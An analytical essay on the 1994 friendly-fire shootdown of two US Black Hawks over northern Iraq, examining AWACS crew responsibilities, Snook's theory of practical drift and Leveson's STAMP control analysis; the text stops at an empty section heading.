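The Black Hawk pilots had told the AWACS crew where they were going, so the crew did not need to identify the helicopters by sight. On leaving Zakhu, the pilots reported that they were flying from "Whiskey" to "Lima". These were code words for real places in the Delta Point system, which hid the route from anyone listening in. The en route controller did not know which towns the words referred to and did not look them up. He assumed the helicopters would stay near the edge of the zone, as they usually did. After the shootdown he looked for the card that explained the codes and found it in the surveillance section of the aircraft.

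He was not unusually careless. At the senior director's court-martial, the defence could not find one AWACS crew member at the home base in Oklahoma who had ever used the Delta Point system. The helicopter pilots clearly thought the controllers were using it, because they used it to give their route.

When the helicopters' signals faded at 10:11, the AWACS crew assumed the helicopters had landed. That had been the right explanation 47 minutes earlier, when the signals faded at Zakhu. This time the helicopters were behind mountains, but the fading signals looked the same.

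The air surveillance officer placed an attention arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about a symbol that no longer had a signal attached, but he never responded. It is unclear whether he missed the arrow or saw and dismissed it. Leveson criticises the accident investigation for not analysing the design of the AWACS displays. Such an analysis might have shown how easily a busy or inattentive person could miss this kind of prompt.

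The senior director was probably not busy. Only four aircraft, the two F-15s and the two Black Hawks, were over the no-fly zone, and AWACS crews train to track hundreds. Leveson points out that many accidents happen in quiet periods, when people are less vigilant.

At 10:21 the crew removed the symbol. The senior director gave two reasons at his court-martial. The symbol no longer had a live signal, so the crew believed the helicopters had landed somewhere. The display also went by data link to commanders on the ground, and the crew did not want to send them a false position. The crew could have suspended the symbol instead, but he argued that this would also have been inaccurate, since they did not know where or when the helicopters had landed. He called dropping it "the most accurate thing for us to do".

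His reasoning makes sense for the symbol's position, but the symbol also showed that friendly helicopters were in the zone, which was still true wherever they were, even if they had landed. When the crew removed the doubtful position, they also removed this correct and much more important information. Wickson reported his first contact a minute later.

The senior director also argued that his radar screen had not identified the helicopters as friendly. This is hard to reconcile with the board's timeline, which has the H marking the Black Hawks back on his screen about six minutes before the missiles hit. By then, however, no one was keeping track of the helicopters in the zone, and the fighter pilots were calling the contact unknown.

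### Who was watching the helicopters?

The crew's testimony, most of it quoted in *Engineering a Safer World*, shows how little they agreed about whose job this was:

| Position | What the officer said |
|---|---|
| Mission crew commander | Nobody had the specific job of monitoring helicopters in the no-fly zone, and the crew believed their orders did not cover them. |
| En route controller | The handover procedures applied only to fighters. There were "no set procedures for any of the helicopters". |
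| No-fly-zone controller | He had never talked to the Black Hawks. |
| Air surveillance officer | Her section was responsible for the area south of the 36th parallel, and the other controllers for everything north of it. |
| Other controllers | The surveillance section was responsible for unknown aircraft wherever they were. |
| Staff weapons director, an instructor | "They're there, but don't pay any attention to them" (his briefing, as another controller remembered it). |
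| Airborne command element | The AWACS tracked Eagle Flight "only as a courtesy". |

On paper, the other controllers were right about surveillance, because Air Force regulations made that section responsible for tracking unknown aircraft throughout the no-fly zone. Piper also quotes an AWACS operations manual that called helicopters a "high interest track" and required the crew to record their position every two minutes over Iraq. But Snook writes that there were no explicit written procedures for controlling helicopters. The public parts of the accident report do not mention a log of helicopter positions, so it is unclear whether any crew kept one.

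Four of the officers in the table later faced charges of dereliction of duty, so they had a motive to say that the job was someone else's. The staff weapons director is a better witness on this point because he was not among the 14 officers whom the military investigated for offences, and what he said reflected badly on him. He called the Black Hawks' work "some kind of a squirrely mission". He also testified that once a helicopter was going to Zakhu, he was not much concerned about it going further or about an F-15 needing to identify it. If an instructor held this view, the crew probably did neglect the helicopters at the time, rather than just claiming so afterwards as an excuse.

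Two instructors were aboard the AWACS. At the time of the shootdown, one was taking a break in the galley. The other, the staff weapons director, had gone to the rest area, read a book and fallen asleep. He described his role as "answer man", there for any questions the crew might have. When he left, the controllers' screens showed only the symbol for the Black Hawks, which the controllers thought were going only to Zakhu.

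It may have made little difference that the instructors were asleep. The staff weapons director testified that he had seen helicopters fly beyond Zakhu before and had not thought it necessary to teach crews the code words that would have told them where the helicopters were going. If he had been awake at a console, he might have reacted to Wickson's calls, but he might equally have told the crew that all was normal.

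The airborne command element had the most relevant experience of anyone aboard, with 19 years in the Air Force and 125 combat missions. The air component's director of operations thought of the officer in this post as his "eyes and ears", but the officer on duty that day could not read his radar display. "I have no idea what those little blips mean," he testified. He presumed that the Black Hawks had landed in the security zone.

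He also misunderstood the most important call, "engaged". He had flown in the right-hand seat of an F-111, a two-seat bomber, and thought the word meant that the pilots were going down for a visual intercept. He said at one of the hearings that he had learned the correct meaning only that morning. In his experience, fighter pilots who found an unknown aircraft asked him for guidance, and he and the AWACS crew then tried to find out whose it was. Since nobody had asked, he believed there was still time.

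The accident board's legal adviser told GAO that the pilots had reason to believe the airborne command element was listening. If they did believe this, his silence would have suggested that he had no objection, but he understood their silence to mean that they had not yet decided anything.

### A weak team or poor instructions?

Snook's chapter on the AWACS crew has two parts, "A Weak Team" and "Diffuse Responsibility: When Everyone's Responsible No One Is". It was the crew's first day together, and several of them had missed their only simulator session. The no-fly-zone controller had qualified just two months before, had since worked on only three training flights and had never held this position. Air Force guidance at the time was to give the position to the least experienced controller, and none of the reports explains why. In Snook's account, such a team was poorly placed to notice that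 none of its members had taken on a particular job.

In his argument about responsibility, Snook describes a "fallacy of social redundancy", the assumption that having several people watch the same thing will make a miss much less likely. This would be true if their mistakes were independent. If each of four people missed a danger one time in ten, all four would miss it only one time in 10,000. But people who know that others are watching may watch less carefully, and people with the same training may share the same mistaken belief. If all four ignore helicopters because they think someone else is following them, having four people is little better than having one.

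Together, the AWACS crew had the information and authority needed to save the Black Hawks, and the way these were divided among them explains well why nobody acted. The en route controller had spoken to the helicopters, the air surveillance officer had noticed that they were missing, the no-fly-zone controller was talking to the fighters, and the airborne command element could stop an attack.

It is harder to show that this crew was weaker than others. Rafferty and colleagues scored the coordination among everyone involved that day at 1.9 out of 3 and suggested that poor coordination was a cause. They did not score an ordinary flight for comparison, so the score cannot show that coordination was worse than usual.

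Leveson does not find inexperience a very convincing explanation. The senior director was on his sixtieth mission over the zone, and all but one of the controllers had served there before. Experienced controllers and the instructors were as confused about helicopters as the newcomers. She thinks it more plausible that commanders above the crew had never given clear instructions.

Her argument is stronger on the neglect of helicopters, because earlier crews had neglected them too, letting the Black Hawks use the wrong Mode I code for months. But clear instructions about helicopters would not necessarily have made the senior director answer the attention arrow, or made the surveillance officer ask again when no answer came. A crew that had worked together longer might have handled that exchange better, so Snook's account remains useful for that part of the failure.

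### The broken console

Snook and Leveson disagree most sharply about the en route controller's seat. He normally sat between the no-fly-zone controller and the tanker controller, who managed refuelling. Because of the broken console, he moved to a spare seat directly behind the senior director, where he was out of his supervisor's sight and no longer beside the no-fly-zone controller.

Snook uses the seat change to explain why the no-fly-zone controller did not know about the Black Hawks. The broken console had separated this controller, who was about to speak to the fighters, from the one who had spoken to the helicopters. On this view, a minor equipment fault helped to cause the shootdown.

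Leveson and colleagues rejected this explanation in 2002, and Leveson repeated their reply in her later book. En route controllers normally kept control of the helicopters instead of handing them over, even when the two controllers sat side by side, so the broken console cannot explain why there was no handover that day. Leveson accepts that the controllers might have talked more about the aircraft in the area if they had sat together, but says nothing guaranteed it. She adds that the en route controller could not have told his colleague where the helicopters were anyway, because he wrongly believed they were near the edge of the zone.

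The point about the handover is decisive on that question alone, because a broken console cannot have caused a custom that also existed on days when every console worked. The point about the helicopters' position is less convincing, because the no-fly-zone controller did not need to know exactly where they were. When Wickson reported a low, slow contact, it would have been enough for someone in the next seat to say that two Black Hawks had left Zakhu and might be in the zone. Three or four minutes before the missiles hit, the en route controller even marked the helicopters' signals as unknown and tried an IFF check, while the no-fly-zone controller was dealing with the pilots who were about to attack.

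So the console failure may have removed a chance to prevent the shootdown, although it did not create the danger. Nobody can say how good that chance was, since the en route controller might have said nothing from his usual seat either. The spare console gave him a working screen but separated him from the no-fly-zone controller, so they lost whatever they would have picked up from sitting next to each other.

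## How did daily practice come apart from written procedure?

On 14 April, the en route controller aboard the AWACS still had charge of the Black Hawks because en route controllers normally kept control of helicopters. The crew had inherited this practice of treating helicopters differently from fighters. It was one of several arrangements, some official and some habits, that left the helicopters outside the air operation's ordinary procedures. Scott Snook's theory of practical drift is meant to explain the habits, but it fits some better than others.

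### How the helicopters came to fly outside the air operation's procedures

In July 1991 the task force's commander issued a plan that set out who commanded whom and who was responsible for what. Two months later the US Commander in Chief, Europe, changed the structure because the work in northern Iraq had changed. He increased the air forces, withdrew a large part of the ground forces, and told the task force to revise its plan to match. Staff began the revision that year, but in 1994 the accident board found no evidence that anyone had finished it. The operation had apparently run for 31 months under a plan written for the old structure.

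The reorganisation also removed the main link between the Military Coordination Center, which ran the helicopters, and the air component, which ran all other aircraft. Leveson and colleagues write that the post providing this link was abolished, while *Engineering a Safer World* says that the man who held it left. Either way, nobody took over his duties. An Army liaison officer would come to the task force's communications centre at Incirlik on request, but none worked there permanently. The task force's chief of staff was the only senior Army member of a mostly Air Force staff and, according to GAO, its most recent arrival.

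Distance made this worse. Every part of the task force except the Military Coordination Center lived and worked at Incirlik, so the helicopter crews at Diyarbakir had little chance to talk informally with the fighter squadrons about each other's flights.

The two sides also planned on different timetables. The air component's planning office published the next day's Air Tasking Order at about 11:30 a.m., and units had it by late afternoon. The helicopters' work changed with the daily needs of the people they served. The Military Coordination Center sent the air component a weekly flight schedule, but it was too incomplete to plan from. Daily situation reports updated the schedule, but they lacked detailed flight information and came too late for the next day's order, and no procedure existed for getting them from the Army side to the air component. A weekly scheduling meeting could have filled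 the gap, but nobody from the helicopter detachment had attended it for three to four months.

This is how the helicopters came to appear in the Air Tasking Order only "as required". The vague entry was probably avoidable, even though the helicopters' work was unpredictable. Commanders added the Black Hawks' flight times to the order as part of corrections that began the day after the shootdown, so they could probably have done something similar earlier.

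The helicopters' exemption from waiting for the fighter sweep was also official. According to Leveson and colleagues, neither the AWACS crews nor the fighter pilots had heard about it. The exemption made sense for the frequent short trips to Zakhu, but much less for a flight to Irbil, deep in the zone, while the fighters were searching for intruders.

Snook devotes a chapter to why Eagle Flight was not integrated into the task force's operations. BookCurl's listing of *Friendly Fire* includes a part titled "Whatever You Divide, You Have to Put Back Together Again". The idea comes from organisation theory. Dividing work among specialised units makes each better at its own job, but somebody then has to coordinate them. In this task force, the Army's and the Air Force's lines of command met only at the commander, who was too senior to coordinate individual flights. The accident board also treated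 the separation as a cause. Its chain of events began with the task force's failure to give its component organisations clear guidance, and later included the failure to integrate helicopter and Air Force operations.

### Snook's theory of practical drift

The separation explains why the helicopters were missing from the schedule, but not why people stopped following the rules they had or why no one corrected this for so long. Snook's explanation is practical drift, which Princeton University Press's page for *Friendly Fire* defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

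One of the theory's three dimensions is how tightly the situation couples an organisation's units. Units are tightly coupled when what one does quickly affects another and there is no slack to absorb a mistake, and loosely coupled when they affect each other weakly, slowly or rarely. Coupling depends on circumstances, so it can change within minutes.

Another dimension is the "logic of action", Snook's term for what guides people's actions. The same person sometimes acts by rule, doing what the written procedure requires, and sometimes by task, doing what the job in front of them seems to need.

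The third dimension is time. An organisation moves through four stages in turn, each a different combination of coupling and logic of action. The trade magazine ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules* sets them out with page references to Snook's book:

| Stage | Coupling | How people act | Do the two match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Tight | By rule | Yes, so the stage is stable |
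| Engineered | Loose | By rule | No, so people begin to change what they do |
| Applied | Loose | By task | Yes, so the stage can last for years |
| Failed | Tight | By task | No, and this is when disaster is most likely |

Planners imagine the worst case, in which every unit depends on every other, and write strict rules for it. Once the organisation starts work, most days are quiet and the units seldom affect each other, so the rules seem to require more effort than necessary. People follow them for a while, but as they gain experience, they drop the parts that take time and bring no visible benefit.

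The drift is the move from the Engineered to the Applied stage. Each day without an accident makes the local way of working look more sensible, and newcomers learn it from colleagues instead of the manual, until it becomes the new rule.

In the Applied stage, people know they have adapted their own work but assume that other groups still follow the original rules. The theory depends most on this assumption. It does little harm as long as the groups rarely depend on each other. But when a rare event suddenly makes them closely dependent, each group acts on a false belief about what the others are doing.

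After the disaster, managers redesign the system, usually by making the rules stricter, and the cycle begins again. Snook warns that "the tighter the rules, the greater the potential for sizable practical drift".

### The handover custom through the four stages

Under the written procedure, the en route controller was supposed to hand an aircraft over to the no-fly-zone controller when it entered the zone, and take it back when it left. One person would then know about every friendly aircraft in the zone, which matters if any two of them might meet.

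For most of the operation, helicopters and fighters seemed unlikely to meet because their height limits kept them far apart. As the AWACS crews understood it, a typical helicopter flight crossed the border, landed at Zakhu and came back. To follow the rule, the controllers would have had to hand the flight over twice so that the no-fly-zone controller could handle it for a few minutes. According to the theory, crews would have done this anyway at first, in the stage it calls "engineered". But there is little evidence for this stage, and none of the main accounts identifies a period when AWACS crews regularly handed helicopters over.

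By 1994 the en route controllers were keeping control of the helicopters instead of handing them over to another controller. Leveson and colleagues think this custom probably developed because two handovers seemed inefficient for aircraft that stayed near the border. AWACS crews came from Oklahoma for about thirty days at a time, so successive crews had to pass the custom on.

A safeguard against outdated training probably helped the gap between practice and written procedure persist. The operation's designers had foreseen that training at home would fall behind practice over Iraq, so they kept instructors permanently in Turkey to fly with each new crew on its first mission. Leveson calls them the "shadow crew". They explained how things were really done, and so taught new crews the local habits, including the neglect of helicopters. Training in Oklahoma did not correct this. The simulator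 session for the crew of 14 April used outdated maps and rules of engagement, and its list of friendly aircraft did not include Black Hawks.

Meanwhile, others relied on the written procedure. The F-15 pilots expected the no-fly-zone controller to know who was in the zone. The Black Hawk pilots believed the AWACS crew was tracking them.

At 10:20 on 14 April, the F-15s entered the no-fly zone while the Black Hawks were flying deep inside it. From then on, the helicopters' safety depended on the no-fly-zone controller knowing about them, but he had never spoken to their crews. The fighter pilots fired on the helicopters at 10:30.

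The theory requires a rare event at this point, but it is not obvious what that event was. Leveson and colleagues suggest that the helicopters behaved unusually by staying longer in the zone and flying more than a few miles into it. But the helicopters' normal work included visits to villages deeper in the zone, as one of the instructors aboard the AWACS knew. The rare event was probably the combination of a deep helicopter flight, a fighter sweep at the same time, and fighter pilots who came down to look and had nobody to tell them what they were looking at.

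In October 1993, helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking their radars onto helicopters too often. If they were right, the two groups were meeting regularly at least six months before the shootdown, and the coupling between them was never as loose as it seemed to the AWACS crews. This is a further difficulty for Snook's account. The account still works if what matters is how loose the coupling appears to the people doing the job, but then the danger was present all along and did not arrive suddenly on 14 April.

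**Redesign.** New orders told the helicopter pilots to monitor the no-fly zone's radio frequency and use its codes, and commanders defined the AWACS crew's duties in more detail. A European Command team made more than 40 recommendations after visiting the operation in mid-1994, a team from Air Combat Command made about 140 that September, and a second European Command team added 166 in October 1995. Under Snook's theory, tightening the rules this much should cause practice to drift from procedure again. The 166 added recommendations may mean that this had already begun, or only that the second team looked harder. Both European Command reports were classified, so outsiders cannot tell which.

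### A "normal accident" in a "highly reliable organization"

Snook's publisher summarises his conclusion as "a normal accident in a highly reliable organization". The phrase joins two theories that usually compete.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a US government summary for people who work on patient safety, gives his two conditions as complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. With tight coupling, the effects spread before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow argued that where both conditions hold, a major accident is almost inevitable eventually, whatever safety measures people take. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

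High reliability theory started from the opposite observation, that some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. Karlene Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability* dates the research to the mid-1980s at Berkeley, where she worked with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin. Karl Weick joined them soon after. One of their best-known cases was the flight deck of an aircraft carrier. Researchers in this tradition credit such safety records to constant training, overlapping checks, close attention to small errors, and a willingness to let the person nearest a problem deal with it.

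On paper, the operation over northern Iraq looked like one of these organisations, with experienced crews, several layers of checks and a long record without a major accident. Snook calls the shootdown normal because the people involved behaved "just the way theory would predict". He uses the word more broadly than Perrow, for whom coupling is mainly a property of the technology, as in a chemical plant where one reaction feeds the next. A few aircraft in a large, mostly empty sky would not usually count as tightly coupled. Snook adds that an operation can be loosely coupled nearly every day and tightly coupled for ten minutes, which makes Perrow's idea useful for organisations it would otherwise leave out.

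The "highly reliable" half of the phrase is harder to defend. By a standard statistical rule, 50,000 hours without a major accident is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate as high as one accident in about 17,000 hours, so the operation's good record could have owed a lot to luck. One of the officers who served as airborne command element also told GAO about close calls in mid-air, unsafe refuelling and unsafe take-offs, and the air component had held a safety meeting about the problem some six weeks before the shootdown. High reliability researchers expect a good organisation to treat near misses as urgent. The task force did hold that meeting, but the helicopter pilots who had complained about radar locks got new radios only after the shootdown, which killed 26 people.

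Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that writers on both normal accidents and high reliability confuse reliability with safety. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) add in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the findings of high reliability research have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. The handover custom shows why the distinction between reliability and safety matters. Crew after crew, en route controllers kept the helicopters instead of handing them over, so the practice was very reliable, but it was dangerous throughout.

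### Did the procedures exist in the first place?

Practice can drift away from a procedure only if there was a procedure and people once followed it. For several of the arrangements that isolated the helicopters, this is doubtful or plainly false:

| What happened | What the written rules required | Was it practical drift? |
|---|---|---|
| En route controllers kept the helicopters | No rule for helicopters; in general, the no-fly-zone controller was responsible for aircraft in the zone | Possibly, but nobody has shown that crews ever did otherwise |
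| Helicopters entered before the fighter sweep | Fighters first, with an official exception for the helicopters | No |
| The Air Tasking Order gave no helicopter times | The order itself listed them "as required" | No |
| Black Hawk crews used the wrong Mode I code | A second code inside the zone, missing from the crews' copy of the order | Not by the crews, though the AWACS controllers had come to accept it |
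| Nobody took over the liaison officer's duties | A plan from before the reorganisation | No, this followed from one decision |
| The helicopter detachment stopped attending scheduling meetings | A weekly meeting | Yes |
| Briefings simplified the rules of engagement | A longer set of conditions to consider before firing | Yes |
| The F-15 pilots did not report the intercept to the airborne command element | Report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft | Possibly |

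The rules of engagement are one of the clearest examples. According to the accident report, briefings and pilots' own memories had reduced the rules to a short version. Some pilots no longer knew that they had to consider whether an aircraft might be in distress or carrying a defector entitled to safe conduct.

It is less clear whether drift explains the failure to report the intercept. The accident board's legal adviser told GAO that contacting the airborne command element "may not have been common practice" by then, which suggests drift. But the air component's director of operations had told the fighter squadrons only a week earlier that the rule still applied. If that reminder reached the pilots, something other than drift explains their failure to report.

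It is unclear whether the handover custom fits the theory, although it seems a natural illustration of it. Leveson and colleagues point out that nobody ever established a procedure for handing over helicopters, but they also describe the controllers' procedures as having changed over time to something more efficient. Both statements can be true only if crews once applied the general rule for aircraft to helicopters and later gave it up. That may have happened, but it is equally possible that the first AWACS crew in 1991 kept the helicopters with the en route controller and every later crew copied them.

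A defender of Snook could argue that the general rule was enough, because it made the no-fly-zone controller responsible for coalition aircraft in the zone, and Black Hawks were coalition aircraft. That is a fair reply, but it shows only that practice differed from written procedure by 1994, not that the difference had developed gradually.

The difference affects which kind of inspection could have prevented the accident. If a practice has drifted from the manual, an inspector can find the problem by comparing the two. But the manual had no entry for helicopter handovers, so an inspector who made that comparison might well have concluded that the controllers were doing nothing wrong. To find the danger, someone had to ask which aircraft the manual had left out.

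### Can anyone see drift before the accident?

A common objection to theories of drift is that they explain accidents only after they happen. Every large organisation departs from its written procedures in hundreds of ways, and most of these departures never hurt anyone. After an accident, an investigator can pick out the few that mattered and arrange them into a steady slide towards disaster. Snook's theory is open to this criticism because an organisation can remain in the Applied stage for years, so the theory is consistent with both a decade without accidents and a disaster next week. He also gives no measure of how much drift is too much.

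Much of what went wrong over northern Iraq was visible at the time. The helicopters transmitted the wrong code on every flight into the zone, anyone could have noticed the empty seat at the scheduling meeting, and the operations plan had an old date on it. The operation's designers had predicted a gap between training and practice, so they created the shadow crew. But nobody could have known that these gaps would coincide on the morning of the shootdown.

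The theory is more useful for deciding where to look than for predicting accidents. If the danger comes from false beliefs about other groups, one can ask the members of each group what they do and what they think the others do, then compare the answers. The helicopter pilots would have said that the AWACS controllers followed their route by its code words, and the controllers would have said that they never used the code words. Asking such questions for an afternoon in March 1994 could have exposed the misunderstanding without anyone having to predict which accident it might cause.

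### When is local adaptation a good thing?

People often depart from procedure to make the work safer, although the word "drift" suggests a decline. The best example comes from the same operation. F-16 pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet the helicopters, so the head of one F-16 squadron went out of his way to get the Black Hawks' flight schedules for his pilots. The F-15 squadron's leader did not, because F-15s did not fly low-level missions. Both squadrons had adapted to their own tasks, and the F-16 squadron's adaptation made its pilots less of a danger to the helicopters.

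Snook evidently saw the problem, since his final chapter has a section called "On Practical Drift: Or Is It Sailing?" The title presumably contrasts a boat carried by the current with one that somebody is steering. ISHN similarly advises safety managers to watch people work before writing a procedure and to let those workers help design it, so that it does not demand more than the job needs.

Leveson and colleagues argue that local fixes, though helpful, hid weak control from above for three years by compensating for it. The F-16 squadron's schedules protected its own pilots but left the official order unchanged, and they contributed to the task force commander's belief that every squadron had the same information. That does not make the squadron leader's initiative a mistake, but he had found a fault in the whole operation and repaired it for only one squadron.

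An adaptation's safety therefore depends heavily on who else knows about it. Keeping the helicopters with one controller throughout a short trip was a reasonable way to save work, and a crew could have kept doing it safely if that controller had told the no-fly-zone controller whenever helicopters were in the zone.

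## What does Leveson's control analysis find?

Leveson examines who should have made sure that the en route controller told his colleague about the helicopters, and how that person would have found out if he did not. She finds that people at every level, from the cockpit to the task force commander, were responsible for preventing friendly fire but lacked the information, instructions or time to do it.

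Leveson's analysis uses STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which attributes accidents to inadequate control of safety and not only to failed parts. In 2002, Leveson and colleagues tried out the then-new model on the shootdown. *Engineering a Safer World* contains the full analysis in a chapter of more than sixty pages.

### How STAMP works

Investigators usually explain an accident as a chain of events. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), objected that such a chain has no natural starting point, so investigators who want someone to blame tend to stop tracing it back when they find someone. Investigators also choose how to explain the links between events. In 1995 an airline pilot approaching Cali in Colombia typed "R" into the navigation computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer selected a different beacon, and the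 aircraft turned towards mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations for what the pilot typed, from his haste to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. An investigator could complete the chain with any of them, and the choice would affect where the fault appears to lie.

STAMP starts from a safety constraint, a condition that must hold to prevent a given accident. Whatever enforces the constraint is a controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a computer. A thermostat is a simple controller. Its goal is the set temperature, its control action is to switch the heating on or off, and its feedback comes from a sensor. It also needs a process model, a picture of the state of what it controls. Here, that is little more than the current temperature and how heating changes it. If someone mounts the sensor in the one warm room of a cold house, the thermostat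 will leave the heating off, although no part of it has failed.

In a large organisation, controllers form a hierarchy in which orders go down and reports come back up. A controller can go wrong by giving an unsafe order, not giving a necessary one, giving an order too early or too late, or ending it too soon or keeping it in force too long. Leveson then looks for the reason. The controller's procedure may be unsafe, or its process model may be wrong. Orders or reports may get lost. The people or machines below may not carry out the order, or two controllers may act on the same thing without coordinating.

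### From the aircraft up to the task force

Friendly fire was a familiar hazard, and the operation had controls against it at every level. This table condenses Leveson's account of why they did not work:

| Level | Safety constraint | Inadequate control | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | No aircraft fires at a friendly one | Fighters and helicopters could not exchange radio messages or a steady IFF reply | The Army and Air Force had updated their radios separately, mountains blocked signals, and nobody has explained the IFF result |
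| Pilots | Know who is in the no-fly zone and follow the rules of engagement | The F-15 pilots fired after a poor visual identification and without reporting to the airborne command element | Almost everyone had told them that no friendly aircraft were there, and they may have misunderstood the rules |
| Airborne command element and mission director | Make sure that pilots follow the rules | Gave no order to hold fire | They did not know where the helicopters were, and the airborne command element expected the pilots to ask first |
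| AWACS controllers | Track every aircraft in the zone and warn fighters about friendly ones | Removed the helicopters' symbol and gave no warning | They had no clear instructions about helicopters |
| Component headquarters | Give everyone accurate schedules and consistent procedures | Left out helicopter times and issued two versions of the Air Tasking Order | The Army and Air Force sides had no working channel between them |
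| Task force commander | Check that the components coordinate their flights | Did not close the gap between them | He believed that they were already coordinating |

At the pilots' level, STAMP helps to distinguish orders that pilots never received from orders they ignored. According to Piper, the task force commander testified that fighters had to stay above 10,000 feet unless he approved an exception. The F-15 pilots flew far lower without asking for one. No investigation followed this up, so Leveson cannot tell whether the pilots never received the restriction or ignored it. A failure to receive it would call for better distribution of orders, while a decision to ignore it would call for better discipline.

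Two rules may also have conflicted. The rules of engagement required pilots to identify an unknown aircraft by eye, but another rule barred them from descending below 10,000 feet without permission, and they could hardly identify a helicopter in a valley from that height. To obey both rules, Wickson would have had to ask permission to descend, which would also have given his superiors time to think.

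The failure at headquarters is easier to trace because the flight's planning was documented. On 8 April the Military Coordination Center's weekly schedule listed a two-helicopter flight for the 14th, and the schedule reached the air component. On 12 April the center's commander asked permission to fly beyond the security zone to the towns of Irbil and Salah ad Din. The task force commander approved the request on 13 April, and by that evening the communications centre at Incirlik had an updated schedule with both towns and a requested entry time of 09:25. The helicopters entered the no-fly zone at 09:21 the next morning.

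None of these later details reached the air component's schedulers, the mission director or the airborne command element. The details arrived too late for that day's staff meetings. The Army side sent them up to the task force's staff, but nobody sent them across or back down to the air component.

The helicopter flight was unusual and hard for staff to overlook, because it carried sixteen high-ranking passengers and had needed the commander's personal approval. The Army's plans often changed too fast to publish, but that does not explain why the details of this flight were not passed on. The final details came too late for the Air Tasking Order but in time for the handwritten sheet of last-minute changes that the F-15 pilots received the next morning.

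Another control, the requirement for AWACS coverage, ensured that an AWACS was in the air but not that anyone aboard tracked the helicopters. The night before the flight, the Army commander at Zakhu asked to fly without this coverage, and the task force's head of operations and plans refused. The helicopter pilots reported to the AWACS crew as required and believed that they were under its control.

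### The commander's mistaken picture

The task force commander, General Pilkington, had final responsibility for coordinating helicopters and fighters. To do this, he needed to know whether fighter pilots were getting the helicopters' schedules. He had no formal reports or audits on this, so he relied on what he saw. He saw more than most commanders would have, because he flew F-16s and often travelled in the Black Hawks.

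At the F-16 briefings, Pilkington noticed that the pilots had the helicopters' times with their daily orders, and he wrongly inferred that every squadron received them. An intelligence officer at the communications centre passed updates only to colleagues in squadrons that requested them. The F-16 staff had requested the updates and added the details to their briefings, but the F-15 squadron across the street had not requested them.

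As a passenger in the Black Hawks, Pilkington got the impression that the AWACS crews were following the flights. The helicopter pilots reported their routes in code words, and nothing suggested that the crews were ignoring these reports. He testified that he thought the code was standard on all AWACS missions. But a passenger could hardly have told by listening whether a controller had looked up the words.

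This control loop could fail without anyone disobeying an order. The feedback from the F-16 briefings was accurate, but it covered only the F-16 squadrons, the one place where someone had already fixed the problem. From it, Pilkington formed a process model in which all the fighter squadrons had the same information. Since he saw no gap, he gave no order to close one.

Leveson and colleagues report that he tried to get a better source by repeatedly asking the commander of the 17th Air Force for an experienced F-15 pilot to join his staff. He was told that none could be spared, and an F-15 pilot filled the post only after the shootdown. Such a pilot might have told him that F-15 briefings did not include helicopter times, but only if either of them had thought to compare the two squadrons' briefings.

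Pilkington's testimony is the only evidence of what he believed, and he gave it when people were already asking who had failed to coordinate the flights. He had a reason to say that everything had looked normal. But the evidence for the difference between the squadrons does not depend on his testimony, and that difference makes his mistake easy to understand.

### Changes that left other parts behind

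Leveson takes the term "asynchronous evolution" from the French psychologist Jacques Leplat. One of her examples from outside this case is the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused navigation software from the Ariane 4. The new rocket followed a different path, which violated an assumption in the software, and it was lost shortly after launch on its first flight.

The same problem recurred over northern Iraq with the Air Force's new radios, the second Mode I code, the task force's old plan and the AWACS crew's outdated simulator tape.

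Asynchronous evolution overlaps with practical drift but is broader. Practical drift happens gradually, without anyone deciding on it, while asynchronous evolution can also begin with a sensible decision made in a day. For example, a senior commander ordered the 1991 reorganisation, which removed the link between the helicopter and fighter planners without creating another.

Watching people at work would not have prevented that. Leveson recommends recording the assumptions behind each safety measure and checking them before any change. For example, the record for the F-15s' radios would have stated that pilots must use the ordinary mode whenever aircraft without the new radios were in the zone. Anyone who then checked the list of such aircraft against the day's flights would have noticed that the Black Hawk was missing from the list.

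Leplat also thought that accidents were most likely where two controllers share one process or control neighbouring ones. He cited a study of the steel industry in which 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage happened where different groups worked together, although these areas accounted for only a small part of the activity. At one iron and steel plant, a signal between the blast furnace and transport departments stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it.

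The percentage may not hold for aviation, but the broken signal closely resembles what happened aboard the AWACS. The Black Hawks usually flew near the edge of the no-fly zone, where the responsibilities of two controllers met. The surveillance section and the other controllers also disagreed about who was responsible for unknown aircraft inside the zone. On the ground, the Military Coordination Center and the air component shared authority over the helicopters, and each could assume the other was handling the details.

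### Pilots who acted before anyone could stop them

The rules of engagement were supposed to slow the pilots down, but Wickson fired two minutes after he called the helicopters Hinds. The officer serving as airborne command element was still expecting the pilots to ask him for guidance. The mission director was on the ground and even less able to intervene.

In this case, the delay came from the controller, whereas delays in a control system usually come from the sensor or from the thing being controlled, such as a room that takes time to warm up. *Engineering a Safer World* compares this with the loss of an F-18 fighter after a mechanical failure sent data to its computer faster than the computer could process them.

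The F-15 pilots had no good reason to hurry. An expert quoted by Snook dismissed the idea that a Hind could threaten an F-15. But some pilots believed they could decide on their own to engage if a threat was imminent. Officials also told GAO that the F-15 pilots had been "very upset" when an airborne command element called off an intercept the week before. The full rules of engagement are secret, so it is hard to say exactly how much freedom they gave a pilot.

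The timing mattered because the airborne command element could stop an attack only by speaking up before the pilot fired. If a pilot has to wait for explicit approval, a slow supervisor only delays the shot. Leveson understands the rules as requiring approval unless there was an immediate threat, and the airborne command element evidently thought so too, but in practice nothing stopped a pilot from firing without asking.

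### Where Snook and Leveson differ

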